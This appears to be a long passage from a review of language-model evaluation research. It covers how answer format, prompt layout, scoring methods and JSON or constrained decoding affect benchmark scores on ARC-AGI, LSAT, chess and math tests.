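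In *Cost-Effective Agent Harnesses for Abstract Reasoning and Generalization on ARC-AGI-1*, Moghe and Chin (2026) used the same model throughout, DeepSeek V3.2 with its thinking mode off. It solved 15.5 per cent of 400 public tasks in one attempt and 30 per cent with a chain of thought. It solved 57.5 per cent when several copies first described the pattern and another then wrote a Python function. Letting the model look for a new pattern when its function failed on the examples raised this to 67.25 per cent.

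The improved systems used many more calls to the model, so code was not the only difference. But their software also ran each function the model wrote on the example grids, where the answer is known, and discarded it if it failed. This check isn't possible when the model writes the grid for the new input directly.

Models can also write a method in plain language instead of code. Moghe and Chin describe two systems by a developer named Berman. In the first, models evolved Python functions, and in the second, they evolved plain-language instructions. The second system scored 79.6 per cent, up from 53.6 for the first, though it also used a newer model. A written method can therefore be useful even when a language model carries it out.

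Recall of one famous algorithm remains a good explanation for success on the standard Tower of Hanoi, but it can't explain success on hundreds of ARC tasks with different rules. Some of the public ARC tasks may still have been in the models' training data.

### Writing code and tracing it

Writing a program and carrying out its steps appear to be different abilities. *Self-Execution Simulation Improves Coding Models* (2026) starts from evidence that models often can't reliably predict what code does, even when they can write it correctly. Training on step-by-step explanations of real program runs, followed by practice at predicting outputs, made models better at simulating code, including their own. They could then use the simulation to choose the best of several candidate programs.

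How much a model may write makes a large difference to its tracing score. *CWM* (2025) presents an open model trained partly to predict how code behaves as it runs. The model gave the correct output of short Python functions about 67 per cent of the time without written working and about 94 per cent with it. When it wrote out the state of the program line by line, it scored about 88 per cent and used less than half as many tokens. A low tracing score can therefore come from a prompt that leaves no room for working, as Codex's 23.2 per cent probably did.

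Longer traces are less reliable. In the tests by Guo and colleagues, GPT-4o solved 78 per cent of puzzles that needed 10 steps, 34 per cent of those that needed 30, and fewer than 10 per cent beyond 50. They model the error rate as rising with each step, so that the chance of completing m steps is at most

exp(−m·e − g·m(m + 1)/2)

where e is the initial error rate and g is the increase per step. Their figures imply an initial error rate of about 2 per cent that grows by a tenth of a percentage point per step. This gives 77, 34 and 10 per cent at 10, 30 and 50 steps, close to the measured results. A constant error rate that matches the model's 50 per cent point, at about 22 steps, would give 73, 39 and 21.

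Guo and colleagues attribute the decline to the architecture of these models, partly because extra training on ideal solutions improved accuracy by only 0.9 points. They report that accuracy falls below half at 19 to 31 steps. GPT-5 has carried out more than 2,000 additions in a row, so this range is not a general limit for language models. The puzzles Guo and colleagues used also require the model to search for a solution, so the text scores don't measure only how well it carries out steps.

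Arithmetic shows the same split between setting up a problem and carrying it out. In *Do LLMs Overthink Basic Math Reasoning?*, Srivastava, Hussain and colleagues (2025) report that Qwen2.5 models that scored above 95 per cent on GSM8K got below 75 per cent on tasks such as sorting and adding lists of numbers. They suspect that the models rely on memorized shortcuts, but a simpler explanation is that the calculations are larger. The lists contain up to 64 numbers between −1,000 and 1,000, whereas about half the numbers in GSM8K are between 0 and 8.

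### What each form of answer measures

| Form of the answer | What success requires | What else can affect the score |
|---|---|---|
| Move list | Obtaining a method and carrying out every step | Length, token budget, reluctance to continue |
| Program the model executes itself | Stating a method and tracing it | Room for written working |
| Program run once | Stating a method in code without a bug | Recall of a known program, coding skill, output notation |
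| Repeated use of an interpreter | Stating a method, reading results and correcting mistakes | Search done by the computer, number of attempts |
| Direct answer to an ARC task | Seeing a pattern and applying it | Size of the grid, one wrong cell |

On the standard Tower of Hanoi, neither a correct program nor a correct move list shows that the model could have discovered the algorithm. Testing that requires a puzzle whose solution the model hasn't seen. A program is then often the better form of answer, because the tester can run it on new sizes of the puzzle to see whether the method is general.

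## How far do wording and layout move scores, and how much is scoring error?

A tester can reword a question, move a line break or add typing errors without changing the task or the form of the answer. Such changes have moved published scores by anywhere from a fraction of a point to 76 points. Some researchers conclude that language models are unstable. Others reply that the models mostly give the same answers, but crude scoring programs fail to recognise them. Good experiments support both views, partly because the two groups tested different changes on different models.

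### The 76-point gap

Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, built a tool called FormatSpread that changes a prompt's layout but not its words. It varies the capital letters in field names such as "Passage" and "Answer", the punctuation after them, the spacing between fields, and the labels of answer options, such as (A) or [A]. The tool then computes a spread for each task:

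spread = highest accuracy among the formats − lowest accuracy among the formats

"Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design" tested ten random prompt formats on each of 53 classification and multiple-choice tasks. The median gap between the best and worst formats was 7.5 accuracy points. The largest was 76 points, for LLaMA-2-13B on a single task. The effect persisted with larger models, more worked examples in the prompt, and training to follow instructions.

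A spread compares the best format with the worst, so trying more formats can widen the spread or leave it unchanged. But format also changed which model scored higher. When either LLaMA-2-13B or the larger LLaMA-2-70B led by at least 2 points in one format, the other led by at least 2 points in a different format 14 per cent of the time. In about three quarters of these reversals, both leads were statistically significant.

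These models are now several generations old. The main results come from log-likelihood scoring, in which the software compares the probabilities that a model assigns to the permitted answers and takes the most probable one as its choice. This method takes little compute and gives a result even when the model would have written something else, but critics blame it for much of the instability.

### Correct answers that a scorer rejects

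Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, tested seven models on six benchmarks, using 12 prompt templates with the same meaning. Four of the models were open, with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and three were commercial models from OpenAI and Google. On five of the benchmarks, they scored the models in two ways. The conventional method used log-likelihood scoring for multiple-choice questions and fixed matching rules for open ones. In the other method, another language model was given the question, the correct answer and the response, and classified whether the two answers meant the same thing.

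Fixed rules can fail on ordinary replies. Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found in *A single character can make or break your LLM evals* that a standard filter could not extract GPT-4o's answers to multiple-choice questions. The filter keeps the first line of a reply and trims the spaces around it. If the correct answer is B and the model writes "The correct answer is (B).", the filter keeps the whole sentence, which does not match "B". A new prompt that leads the model to write a sentence instead of a single letter would then make it look worse at the subject.

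The choice of scorer greatly affected the results for Google's Gemma-2-9B on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions unrelated to the ARC grid puzzles. Under log-likelihood scoring, its accuracy ranged from 25 per cent, no better than guessing, to 90 per cent depending on the template, with a standard deviation of 28 points. When a language model judged the written answers, the average was 90 per cent and the standard deviation was half a point. The paper also gives a range of 17 points for the judged scores, which must be a mistake, because 12 scores with that range would have a standard deviation of at least 3.5 points.

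The ranking of the four open models also became more stable across templates. Hua and colleagues measured this with a rank correlation, which is 1 when two templates give the same order and averages about 0 when the orders are unrelated. The correlation rose from 0.30 to 0.92 on ARC-Challenge, but only from 0.15 to 0.50 on GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, where the order still depended heavily on the template.

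A language-model judge is not always necessary, because a careful set of rules can be as stable. On the MATH benchmark, the conventional scorer uses algebra software to check whether two expressions are equal, and the rank correlation was 0.96 with either that scorer or a judge.

On the multiple-choice tests, however, the two methods mark different outputs. Log-likelihood scoring makes the model choose immediately from a fixed list, while the judge scores a response the model wrote freely, possibly with some working. Part of the improvement may come from letting the model answer in its usual way rather than from more accurate marking.

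Human annotators also marked answers to 50 questions from each benchmark. All 12 templates led to the same verdict on 73 per cent of the questions. On the other 27 per cent, the verdict depended on the template, and on GPQA Diamond this share was 48 per cent. Hua and colleagues take the agreement as evidence that templates hardly matter, but a template can change which questions a model gets right without changing its average score, because the questions it gains make up for those it loses.

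### The wording of the answer options

Log-likelihood scoring can also go wrong when the question is perfectly clear, because it depends on how the test's author worded each option. For a question q and options a₁ to aₘ, the software picks the option with the highest value of

log P(aᵢ | q)

The probability of a phrase is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. If each token has a probability of 0.5, a three-token answer gets 0.125 and an eight-token answer with the same meaning gets about 0.004. Unusual words also lower the probability. In *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* (Janeiro, Videau and colleagues, 2026), for example, the models gave "Streak test" a higher probability than "Drag an edge of the mineral across a tile".

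To separate knowledge from familiarity with a phrase, the team trained two small English models from scratch. One learned from ordinary web text, and the other from the same text translated into Spanish and back, which changed the wording but kept the content. Under standard scoring, the first model scored 2.3 points higher on ARC-Easy, a set of easier science questions, and 4.4 points higher on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most sensible continuation of a text.

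The team's method, ParaEval, gives each option up to five extra wordings and scores the option by its most probable wording. The gap on ARC-Easy shrank to 0.1 points, and on HellaSwag the model that had been behind moved ahead by 1.3 points. The team also compared English models with Spanish models trained on a translation of the same text. For the largest pair, with 8 billion parameters, the gap on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering dozens of subjects, fell from 3.4 to 0.4 points. The usual correction, dividing an answer's score by its length, widened the gap between the languages.

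In another experiment, Janeiro and colleagues gave extra wordings only to the correct answer, which raised the smallest English model's accuracy on ARC-Easy by about 8 points. The increase is weak evidence of hidden knowledge, because an option with several chances to score highly can only gain. When every option had the same number of wordings, which is a fairer test, some scores fell, so a single wording can inflate a score as well as lower it. The same model's accuracy on HellaSwag dropped by about 3 points, probably because awkward wording had made the wrong options easy to dismiss.

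These errors amount to a few points, much less than the largest effects of layout. They matter most when a tester compares two models with similar scores.

### Typing errors, padding and paraphrase

Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Brittlebench*, make the strongest recent case that the models themselves are unstable. Their tests include Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5 with minimal thinking and six open models. They change the prompts in four ways:

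- **Word-level changes** add typos or spaces, split or merge words, or drop small words such as "of".
- **Padding** puts five quotation marks, spaces or line breaks at each end of the prompt.
- **Augmentation** adds a persona, an emotional appeal or an explanatory rewording.
- **Paraphrase** rewords the question.

The table gives the average loss over six multiple-choice benchmarks, in percentage points, for the most harmful change of each kind.

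| Model | Word-level | Padding | Augmentation | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5, minimal thinking | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

Paraphrasing barely lowers scores for most of the models. GPT-5 is the exception, perhaps because it was allowed so little reasoning. Hua and colleagues also used paraphrased templates, so the two papers largely agree on this kind of change.

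Scoring error is less likely to explain the word-level losses, but the changes to the wording are also severe. By default, each word has a 50% chance of getting a typo. A language model checked 2,400 altered questions and classified all but five as still containing the information needed to answer them. But the altered questions are harder to read, and many people would also make more mistakes on them.

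Scoring errors probably explain some of the largest losses. The scorer accepted only a letter inside a particular tag. When the prompts contained worked examples, Llama 3.1 8B's score fell from 33 to 11 per cent once quotation marks surrounded them. Guessing would score roughly 20 to 25 per cent on these tests, so many of the replies probably had no answer the scorer could read.

Scoring error may also account for some of Claude Opus 4.5's losses. Typos, dropped words and long runs of spaces lowered its score by 5.1 points on average in the main results. In a separate analysis of those three changes, which excluded every question where the scorer could not extract an answer, the loss was only 2.8 points. The two figures weight the benchmarks differently, so the comparison is rough. In the second analysis, asking the model to reason step by step reduced the loss only slightly, to 2.4 points.

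The losses on programming tasks have a different cause. With word-level changes, Qwen3-32B's score on HumanEval, a set of short Python exercises, fell from 37 to 1 per cent. The model copied the broken words into its code and wrote lines such as `return numbe r - i nt(numbe r)`. The scorer is correct to reject this code because it can't run, but the logic is right, so the failure isn't one of reasoning.

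### How much of the variation comes from the prompt

An average loss does not show how often individual answers change. Romanou and colleagues therefore divide the variation in a model's results into two parts. Let pᵢ be the share of prompt versions on which the model gets question i right. Then

total variance = variance of pᵢ across questions + average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)

The first term, the variance between questions, is large when a model always gets some questions right and others wrong. The second, the variance between prompts, is large when changing the prompt changes whether the model gets the same question right. Suppose two models both score 50 per cent. One is always right on half the questions and always wrong on the rest, so all its variance comes from the questions. The other is right on half the versions of every question, so all its variance comes from the prompts.

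The prompt's share was about half for most open models and more than a quarter for the commercial ones. This doesn't mean half of a model's score depends on the prompt, because changes in opposite directions can cancel out. The shares are also upper limits, because the team ran each prompt only once, and any difference that would have appeared on a rerun counts as an effect of the wording.

### One character between the examples

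The delimiter, the character that separates the worked examples in a prompt, is an even smaller detail. Su and colleagues tried 30 delimiters, including the line break, the comma and "#", and changed nothing else. The table shows the accuracy gap, in points, between the best and worst delimiters.

| Model | MMLU | ARC-Challenge | CommonsenseQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 18.3 | 5.8 | 29.1 |
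| Qwen2.5 7B | 23.5 | 1.8 | 5.1 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 29.4 | 10.5 | 16.4 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 16.1 | 2.6 | 40.0 |

The effect depends heavily on the test. Qwen's accuracy hardly changed on ARC-Challenge but moved by more than 23 points on MMLU. The largest model was the least sensitive of the four on MMLU and the most sensitive on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge.

Naming the delimiter in the prompt's introduction raised Qwen's average on MMLU from 49.7 to 63.9 per cent. The scoring method stayed the same, so part of the original loss probably came from the model's difficulty in telling where one example ended and the next began. But these models were scored by log-likelihood, and nobody has shown how much of the effect would remain if a judge graded their written answers.

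GPT-4o, which the team scored from its written replies, had the largest spread on MMLU, at 45.6 points. Two delimiters caused most of that spread. Accuracy was 33 per cent with a question mark and 49 per cent with a colon, while the other 28 delimiters gave between 61 and 79 per cent. The team had replaced a filter that could not parse GPT-4o's sentences, but the new one still does not allow for, for example, an answer letter in bold type. Reading the replies to the question-mark prompts would show whether GPT-4o chose wrong answers or wrote its answers in a style the filter missed.

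### Reasoning models on a law school test

Much of this evidence comes from models that answer without a long chain of thought. In *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*, however, Ku (2026) gave eight reasoning models 1,037 questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, using three prompts: a plain request for the answer, a description of the model as an expert instructor with a prescribed method for eliminating options, and an instruction to reply with a single letter and nothing else.

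| Model | Plain question | Expert and method | Letter only |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 98.8% | 98.6% | 98.6% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 97.9% | 98.0% | 97.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 Distill 7B | 56.7% | 57.9% | 56.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1 Distill Llama 8B | 63.2% | 61.7% | 62.7% |

None of the eight models showed a significant difference overall. For GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, statistical tests also ruled out a difference of more than 2 points. The two small models' results varied too much to rule out a difference of that size. On a separate test of only 77 questions, the Llama version appeared to gain 17 points from the letter-only prompt, but the gain disappeared on the larger set.

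Shuffling the answer options changed whether the small models were right on 25 to 30 per cent of the questions, but it changed only five of GPT-5's 1,037 results. When Ku asked the small models each question five times in the same form, they gave the same answer every time on fewer than half of the questions. Most of the apparent effect of shuffling is therefore probably random variation, so a test with one run per prompt can overstate the effect of wording.

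Switching off thinking changed scores more than any of the prompts did, lowering GPT-5's by 3.4 points and Claude Opus 4's by 2.5. The letter-only prompt did no harm, perhaps because it restricted only the final answer and the models could still think first.

The result may not hold for harder questions. A model can answer an easy question correctly with almost any prompt, and nearly all of these questions were easy for the best models. All three prompts were also cleanly written, so the experiment did not test the effect of typos or unusual delimiters.

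### The same chess position in three notations

Layout can also affect how easily a model can use the information in a prompt. Kolasani, Saplin and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Chess*, had models play against an opponent that chose its moves at random. By default, the models saw the board as a grid of unicode chess symbols. In other versions they saw a grid of plain letters, known as ASCII, or a single line in Forsyth–Edwards Notation (FEN). After White's opening pawn move to g4, the last two look like this:

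```
ASCII    rnbqkbnr
         pppppppp
         ........
         ........
         ......P.
         ........
         PPPPPP.P
         RNBQKBNR

FEN      rnbqkbnr/pppppppp/8/8/6P1/8/PPPPPP1P/RNBQKBNR b KQkq - 0 1
```

In the FEN board, capital letters are White's pieces and each number is a count of empty squares. The score is the percentage of games won, with a draw counting as half a win. Both models ran at low reasoning effort.

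| Model | Unicode | ASCII | FEN |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 73.3 | 88.3 | 95.0 |
| Grok 3 Mini | 61.7 | 63.3 | 63.3 |

Each figure comes from only 30 games. Chance could easily produce o4-mini's 15-point gain with the ASCII board, but is less likely to explain the 22-point gain with FEN. The FEN line also contains slightly more information than the grids, because it includes whose turn it is and which side can still castle.

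The notation may have helped the model understand the position, or it may have reduced mistakes in the dialogue, and the win rate doesn't show which. On each turn, the model had to use an exact command to request the board, request the legal moves or make a move. Across the wider benchmark, games ended early mainly because the software couldn't interpret a reply as one of these commands. When the prompt supplied the board and the legal moves, leaving only the command to make a move, o4-mini scored 96.7 even with the unicode board. Its default score of 73.3 therefore understated how well it could play.

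### Where each explanation holds

The claim that scoring causes most of the instability holds best for clean paraphrases, particularly when the scorer relies on log-likelihood or a rigid pattern. The same models can look far more stable when the scorer accepts any equivalent answer. The claim holds less well for damaged text, for prompts where the model must infer where the examples end, and for input notations that a model handles poorly. A better scorer would not fix the broken code on HumanEval or increase the number of games o4-mini wins.

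The effect of wording also depends on the type of model. Large reasoning models gave nearly the same results with all three LSAT prompts, while smaller models changed many individual answers. Llama 3.1 70B still had a 40-point spread on CommonsenseQA, so scale alone does not guarantee stable scores. Both explanations can hold for the same test, because a model's average can stay stable under a good scorer while its answers to particular questions change.

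### Shifts that change the ranking

A change in the prompt can lower every model's score without affecting which is better. To separate the two effects, write the score of model m with format f as

score = aₘ + b_f + c_mf

Here aₘ is the model's average level, b_f is the shift that the format causes in all models, and c_mf is the remaining shift specific to that model and format. Only c_mf can change the order of the models. The results for the six open models in *Brittlebench*, again averaged over six benchmarks, include an example of each effect.

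| Model | Original prompt | With typos | With quotation marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 81.5% | 74.0% | 76.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 78.5% | 70.0% | 62.0% |
| Qwen3-4B | 75.7% | 66.4% | 68.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 66.4% | 58.9% | 59.8% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 64.7% | 57.6% | 54.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 43.5% | 34.2% | 21.9% |

Typos lower every model's score by 7 to 9 points and don't change the ranking. Quotation marks lower scores by 5 to 22 points and drop Qwen3-8B below the smaller Qwen3-4B. Quotation marks are therefore a bigger problem for a tester trying to find the best model, even though typos lower scores more for half of the models.

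The order is less stable on individual benchmarks. Romanou and colleagues report that a single change altered the ranking of these six models in 63 per cent of cases. That figure counts any change in order, including a swap between two models with almost equal scores. The average rank correlation with the original order was 0.82 for typos and 0.67 for quotation marks. A correlation of 0.82 is about what would result if three separate pairs of neighbouring models swapped places.

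Su and colleagues' delimiter experiment only partly supports their claim that a tester can put any model in the lead by changing one character. Changing the delimiter between examples does change the ranking on MMLU. With a line break, Gemma 2 9B leads, followed by Qwen2.5 7B and then Llama 3.1 8B. With a question mark, Qwen leads and Gemma comes last. But when all three models use the same delimiter, Qwen leads with 25 of the 30 delimiters and Gemma with the other five, so Llama never leads. To put Llama first, the tester would have to give it a delimiter that suits it and give the other two models delimiters that don't suit them.

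## Does answering in JSON or another fixed structure weaken reasoning?

Software that uses a language model usually needs the answer in a form it can read reliably. The most common choice is JSON, which puts each piece of information in a named field, as in `{"answer": 42}`. Requiring JSON has lowered some models' scores on mathematics problems by more than 30 percentage points and left others unchanged. The largest losses tend to occur when the format leaves a model too little room to reason before it answers, but that doesn't explain all of them. Researchers disagree about whether the losses come from asking for the format or from enforcing it.

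### How constrained decoding works

A tester can ask for JSON in the prompt and rely on the model to comply. The alternative is constrained decoding, in which software blocks, at each step of generation, every token that would break the required syntax. Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026), in *The Format Tax*, write the rule as

p_constrained(xₜ | x₍<ₜ₎) ∝ p(xₜ | x₍<ₜ₎) · 1[xₜ is valid]

Here xₜ is the next token and x₍<ₜ₎ is the text so far. The last factor is 1 for a permitted token and 0 for a blocked one. The sign ∝ means the software rescales the remaining probabilities to add up to 1.

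Suppose the answer must be a whole number, and the model has just written `{"answer": `.

| Next token | Model's probability | After blocking |
|---|---|---|
| The | 0.8 | 0 |
| 42 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| 48 | 0.1 | 0.5 |

The software blocks "The" because no number can start with it. Whether this helps depends on what the model would have written next. Suppose the correct answer is 42 and the unconstrained model starts with "The" 80 per cent of the time, then works through the problem and reaches 42 nine times in ten. Otherwise it gives a bare number, which is 42 half the time. The model would then be right 82 per cent of the time without the constraint and 50 per cent with it. But a scorer that accepts only a bare number would give the unconstrained model 10 per cent, so the constraint would appear to improve accuracy by 40 points.

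Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, prove that under certain conditions blocking can't lower accuracy. If the prompt and the working are fixed, the probability of the correct answer Y* becomes

P_constrained(Y*) = P(Y*) / (Z₁ · Z₂ · … · Z_T)

where Zₜ is the total probability of the permitted tokens at step t. No Z can exceed 1, so the division can only raise the probability or leave it unchanged. In the example, it is 0.1 / 0.2 = 0.5. The proof assumes that the constraint permits the correct answer and that an answer in the wrong format counts as wrong. It doesn't cover a constraint that prevents the model from doing its working, which is what causes the loss in the example.

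Blocking invalid tokens one at a time can also lead a model into an unlikely answer. For example, a model might start with A 90 per cent of the time and B the rest, but only 1 per cent of its answers starting with A are valid, while all those starting with B are. The constrained model still starts with A 90 per cent of the time. If the tester instead let the model write freely and discarded the invalid answers, only about 8 per cent of the remaining answers would start with A. Some decoding methods approximate this second result.

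### An early dispute over unequal prompts

Tam, Wu and colleagues (2024) found in *Let Me Speak Freely?* that stricter output formats generally lowered accuracy on reasoning tasks. They compared free text with several ways of obtaining structured answers from models such as GPT-3.5 Turbo, Claude 3 Haiku and Llama 3 8B. The reasoning tasks were GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems; Last Letter, in which a model joins the last letters of a list of names; and Shuffled Objects, in which it tracks who holds what after a series of swaps. On classification tasks, such as choosing one of 49 diagnoses, a strict format sometimes helped, probably because it ruled out invalid choices.

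Some of the losses had simpler causes. On Last Letter, GPT-3.5 Turbo in JSON mode put the answer before the reasoning in every response, so it had to answer without working through the problem first. Claude 3 Haiku's score on GSM8K fell from 86.5 per cent with free text to 23.4 per cent with a fixed JSON schema, the list of fields an answer must contain. But about 60 per cent of its JSON answers couldn't be parsed, which may account for most of the fall. Parsing failures don't explain every loss, since Llama 3 8B scored 38 points lower with JSON on Last Letter even though almost all of its JSON could be parsed.

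In November 2024, Kurt published a rebuttal, *Say What You Mean*, on the blog of .txt, the company behind the constrained-decoding library Outlines. Kurt showed that one of the JSON prompts included the instruction "You must use the tool" but did not name a tool, mention JSON or list the fields. With better prompts, Llama 3 8B scored slightly higher with enforced JSON than without it on all three reasoning tasks: 78 against 77 per cent on GSM8K, 77 against 73 on Last Letter and 44 against 41 on Shuffled Objects. The company has a commercial interest in this result, and the Last Letter gain is only six questions out of 150.

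Castillo (2024), in *Structured outputs can hurt the performance of LLMs*, noted that on GSM8K and Last Letter both of Kurt's prompts asked for JSON, and only the enforcement differed. Kurt's comparison could therefore detect harm from enforcing the format but not from requesting it. Castillo wrote a separate free-text prompt and still found that Llama 3 8B did about as well with structured answers. However, GPT-4o-mini's accuracy on Shuffled Objects fell from 95 to 90 per cent under an enforced schema, and from 93 to 66 per cent when the prompts contained three worked examples.

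### Asking for the format or enforcing it

Lee and colleagues measured the two effects separately. They tested six open and four closed models on MATH-500 (competition problems), GPQA Diamond, and ZebraLogic (logic puzzles). The models had to answer in JSON, XML, Markdown or LaTeX. XML marks each field with opening and closing tags, while Markdown and LaTeX are notations for laying out documents.

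The format penalty is the accuracy with a free-form answer minus the accuracy with the required format. The 144 comparisons for the open models covered each combination of model, test and format, with and without enforcement. The format caused a statistically significant loss of accuracy in 72 comparisons and a significant gain in four. If formats had no effect, chance would produce about four of each. Losses were most common on MATH-500 (40 of 48 comparisons) and rare on GPQA (6 of 48).

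Most of the drop in accuracy came when the prompt requested a format, before software enforced it. Average accuracy was 61.5 per cent with free-form answers, 57.3 per cent when the prompt requested a format, and 55.7 per cent when software also enforced it. When the prompt stayed the same and enforcement was switched on or off, 39 of 72 combinations showed a significant effect, and in 36 of those the instruction alone was enough to produce it.

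Enforcement had a larger effect on some combinations than these averages suggest. On MATH-500, requesting JSON answers lowered the six open models' scores by an average of 6.6 points, and enforcing the format increased the average drop to 11.0 points.

A format request can harm reasoning by changing how much working a model writes. In Lee and colleagues' data, 71 per cent of structured answers were shorter than the free-form answer to the same question, and correct answers most often became wrong where the length changed most. This is only a correlation, and the team ran each question once with random sampling, so some answers would have changed on a rerun even in the same format. A format request can also affect answers that need no working. *Structured Output Collapses Answer Diversity Across 44 Language Models* (2026) reports that asking for a data format made models' one-word answers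 to prompts such as "Name a tree" more predictable on average.

When asked for a structured answer, Claude Haiku 4.5 gained 1.2 points on average, and two other recent closed models, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4 nano, gained 2.5 each. But GPT-5.4 nano's accuracy on MATH-500 fell by 59 points when the software enforced XML. The model often filled the answer field with a placeholder such as "Proceed to solve by algebraic constraints" instead of doing the calculation. Enforced JSON caused no such loss on that test, so Lee and colleagues suspect that the model's training in structured answers covered mainly JSON.

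Verma's chapter "The Format Tax Is the Decoder, Not the Request" reaches the opposite conclusion about the source of the penalty. The test used 200 GSM8K questions and five runs per condition, with thinking switched off.

| | Qwen3-8B | gpt-oss-20b | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy with free-form answers | 90.9% | 73.8% | 83.9% |
| Accuracy with JSON requested | 95.1% | 79.5% | 80.5% |
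| Accuracy with JSON enforced | 93.9% | 75.1% | 55.2% |
| Points lost through the request | −4.2 | −5.7 | 3.4 |
| Further points lost through enforcement | 1.2 | 4.4 | 25.3 |

The conclusion depends heavily on Llama 3.1 8B. The other two models did better with enforced JSON than with free-form answers. Even for Llama, the result may not hold in another setup, because Kurt found no loss from enforcement on GSM8K with the closely related Llama 3 8B. Kurt's prompt included an example in the enforced structure, and a program checked that the example matched that structure. Enforcement could lower accuracy much more when the prompt leads a model to write something the software doesn't permit.

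Lee and colleagues found that requesting JSON lowered Qwen3-8B's score on MATH-500 by 9.1 points, while Verma found that it raised the same model's score on GSM8K by 4.2 points. GSM8K is much easier than MATH-500, and the studies also used different prompts. These results don't support a general rule that the request causes the penalty, or that the decoder does.

Nguyen and colleagues mostly agree with Lee. They tested open models with up to 32 billion parameters and found that enforcing the output format maintained or improved accuracy when the prompt and expected format stayed the same. They attribute the gaps between formats mainly to differences in the prompts. The kind of training may also matter. Schall and de Melo's *The Hidden Cost of Structure* found that base models, which are not trained to follow instructions, often benefited from constrained decoding, while instruction-tuned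 models often did worse with it on text-generation tasks.

### Tests that found almost no effect

Yuan, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying the Impact of Structured Output Format on Large Language Models*, report no causal effect of the format on GPT-4o in 43 of 48 scenarios. They tested JSON, XML and YAML on eight reasoning datasets, requesting each format in the prompt without enforcing it. They also asked the model to solve each problem as a chef, a detective, a judge or an artist, to check that the results didn't depend on one wording.

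The 48 scenarios are 24 combinations of dataset and format, each counted once at a 5 per cent significance level and once at 10 per cent. At the 5 per cent level, two combinations showed a statistically significant difference. JSON lowered accuracy on Shuffled Objects from 99.2 to 96.5 per cent, and YAML raised it on Last Letter from 94.0 to 97.7 per cent. Chance alone would produce about one such result in 24 tests, so there is little sign of any effect.

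A test can also miss a real effect if it has too few questions or if the model already answers nearly all of them correctly. On a set of 40 questions about running computer networks, GPT-4o scored 25 per cent with free text and 33 per cent with JSON, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. On GSM8K, Last Letter and Shuffled Objects, GPT-4o scored more than 93 per cent, which left little room for a format to help or hurt.

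The schema was also simple, with a reasoning field followed by an answer field. The result is good evidence that a short schema does little harm to a capable model on easy tasks. In the same study, OpenAI's o3 was consistently unaffected, while smaller models showed effects in 7 of 24 scenarios.

Yuan and colleagues also found that five of the 150 questions in the Last Letter test contain five words instead of four, because a name such as "Juan Pablo" counts as two. The correct answers to these questions have five letters, but Kurt's JSON schema allowed exactly four, so a model using constrained decoding with that schema couldn't give them. The proof by Nguyen and colleagues doesn't apply to a constraint like this.

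### The same content in prose and in JSON

JSON prompts often ask for additional content, such as a restatement of the problem, a list of the known values or a check of each step, which could affect accuracy even without JSON. Fan (2026) controlled for this in *Capacity, Not Format* with a prompt that asked for the same content in ordinary prose.

The test used 100 problems from the hardest level of the MATH dataset and averaged the results over three runs. The JSON prompt had 1,774 characters and required seven sections, from a restatement of the problem to a final answer. The prose prompt required the same seven sections under plain headings. A third prompt, with 82 characters, told the model to think step by step and give a number. Comparing the short prompt with the prose prompt measures the effect of the extra content, and comparing the prose prompt with the JSON prompt measures the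 effect of the notation.

| Model | Short prompt | Detailed prose | JSON |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 89.3% | 89.0% | 88.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 88.7% | 80.7% | 52.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 62.3% | 53.7% | 34.3% |

Haiku lost 36 points in all, 28 of them between prose and JSON. Much of this was truncation. The token limit was 2,048, and 49 per cent of Haiku's JSON responses reached it. Raising the limit recovered most of the loss:

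| Token limit | Haiku's accuracy with JSON | Responses cut off |
|---|---|---|
| 2,048 | 52.5% | 49% |
| 4,096 | 81.7% | 9% |
| 8,192 | 84.0% | 2% |

At the highest limit, Haiku scored better with JSON than it had with the prose prompt. The remaining 4.7-point gap between JSON and the short prompt could therefore come from the extra content rather than the notation. Truncation may also have lowered the prose score, so a fair comparison would rerun the prose prompt with the higher limit.

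Fan reports that the scorer could extract an answer from every response, and concludes that all the differences reflect reasoning errors. But when the scorer couldn't parse the JSON, it took the last number in the text, even if the response stopped halfway through the reasoning.

GPT-4o-mini's results are much better evidence that JSON itself can hurt reasoning. The model scored about 19 points lower with the JSON prompt than with the prose prompt, although both asked for the same content. None of its responses were cut off, and quadrupling the token limit raised its JSON score only from 34 to 36 per cent. Fan's explanation is that tracking brackets, quotation marks and field names competes with the mathematics for the model's limited capacity. The experiment didn't measure this competition directly.

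The amount of structure also affects accuracy. When Fan asked for only a reasoning field and an answer field, GPT-4o-mini scored 58 per cent, about the same as with free text. Its accuracy fell to 47 per cent when the schema also required a list of separate steps, and to 36 per cent with the full seven sections. These schemas differ in length, number of fields and nesting, so the experiment doesn't show which difference caused the drop.

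Sonnet's result is less certain than it appears in the table. In a later rerun with the long schema, it scored 60 and 63 per cent, while its scores under the other conditions were stable. Fan attributes the drop to a change in the provider's service and keeps the original figures. If Fan is right, a service change can produce a format penalty of about 30 points even when the prompt and the model's name stay the same.

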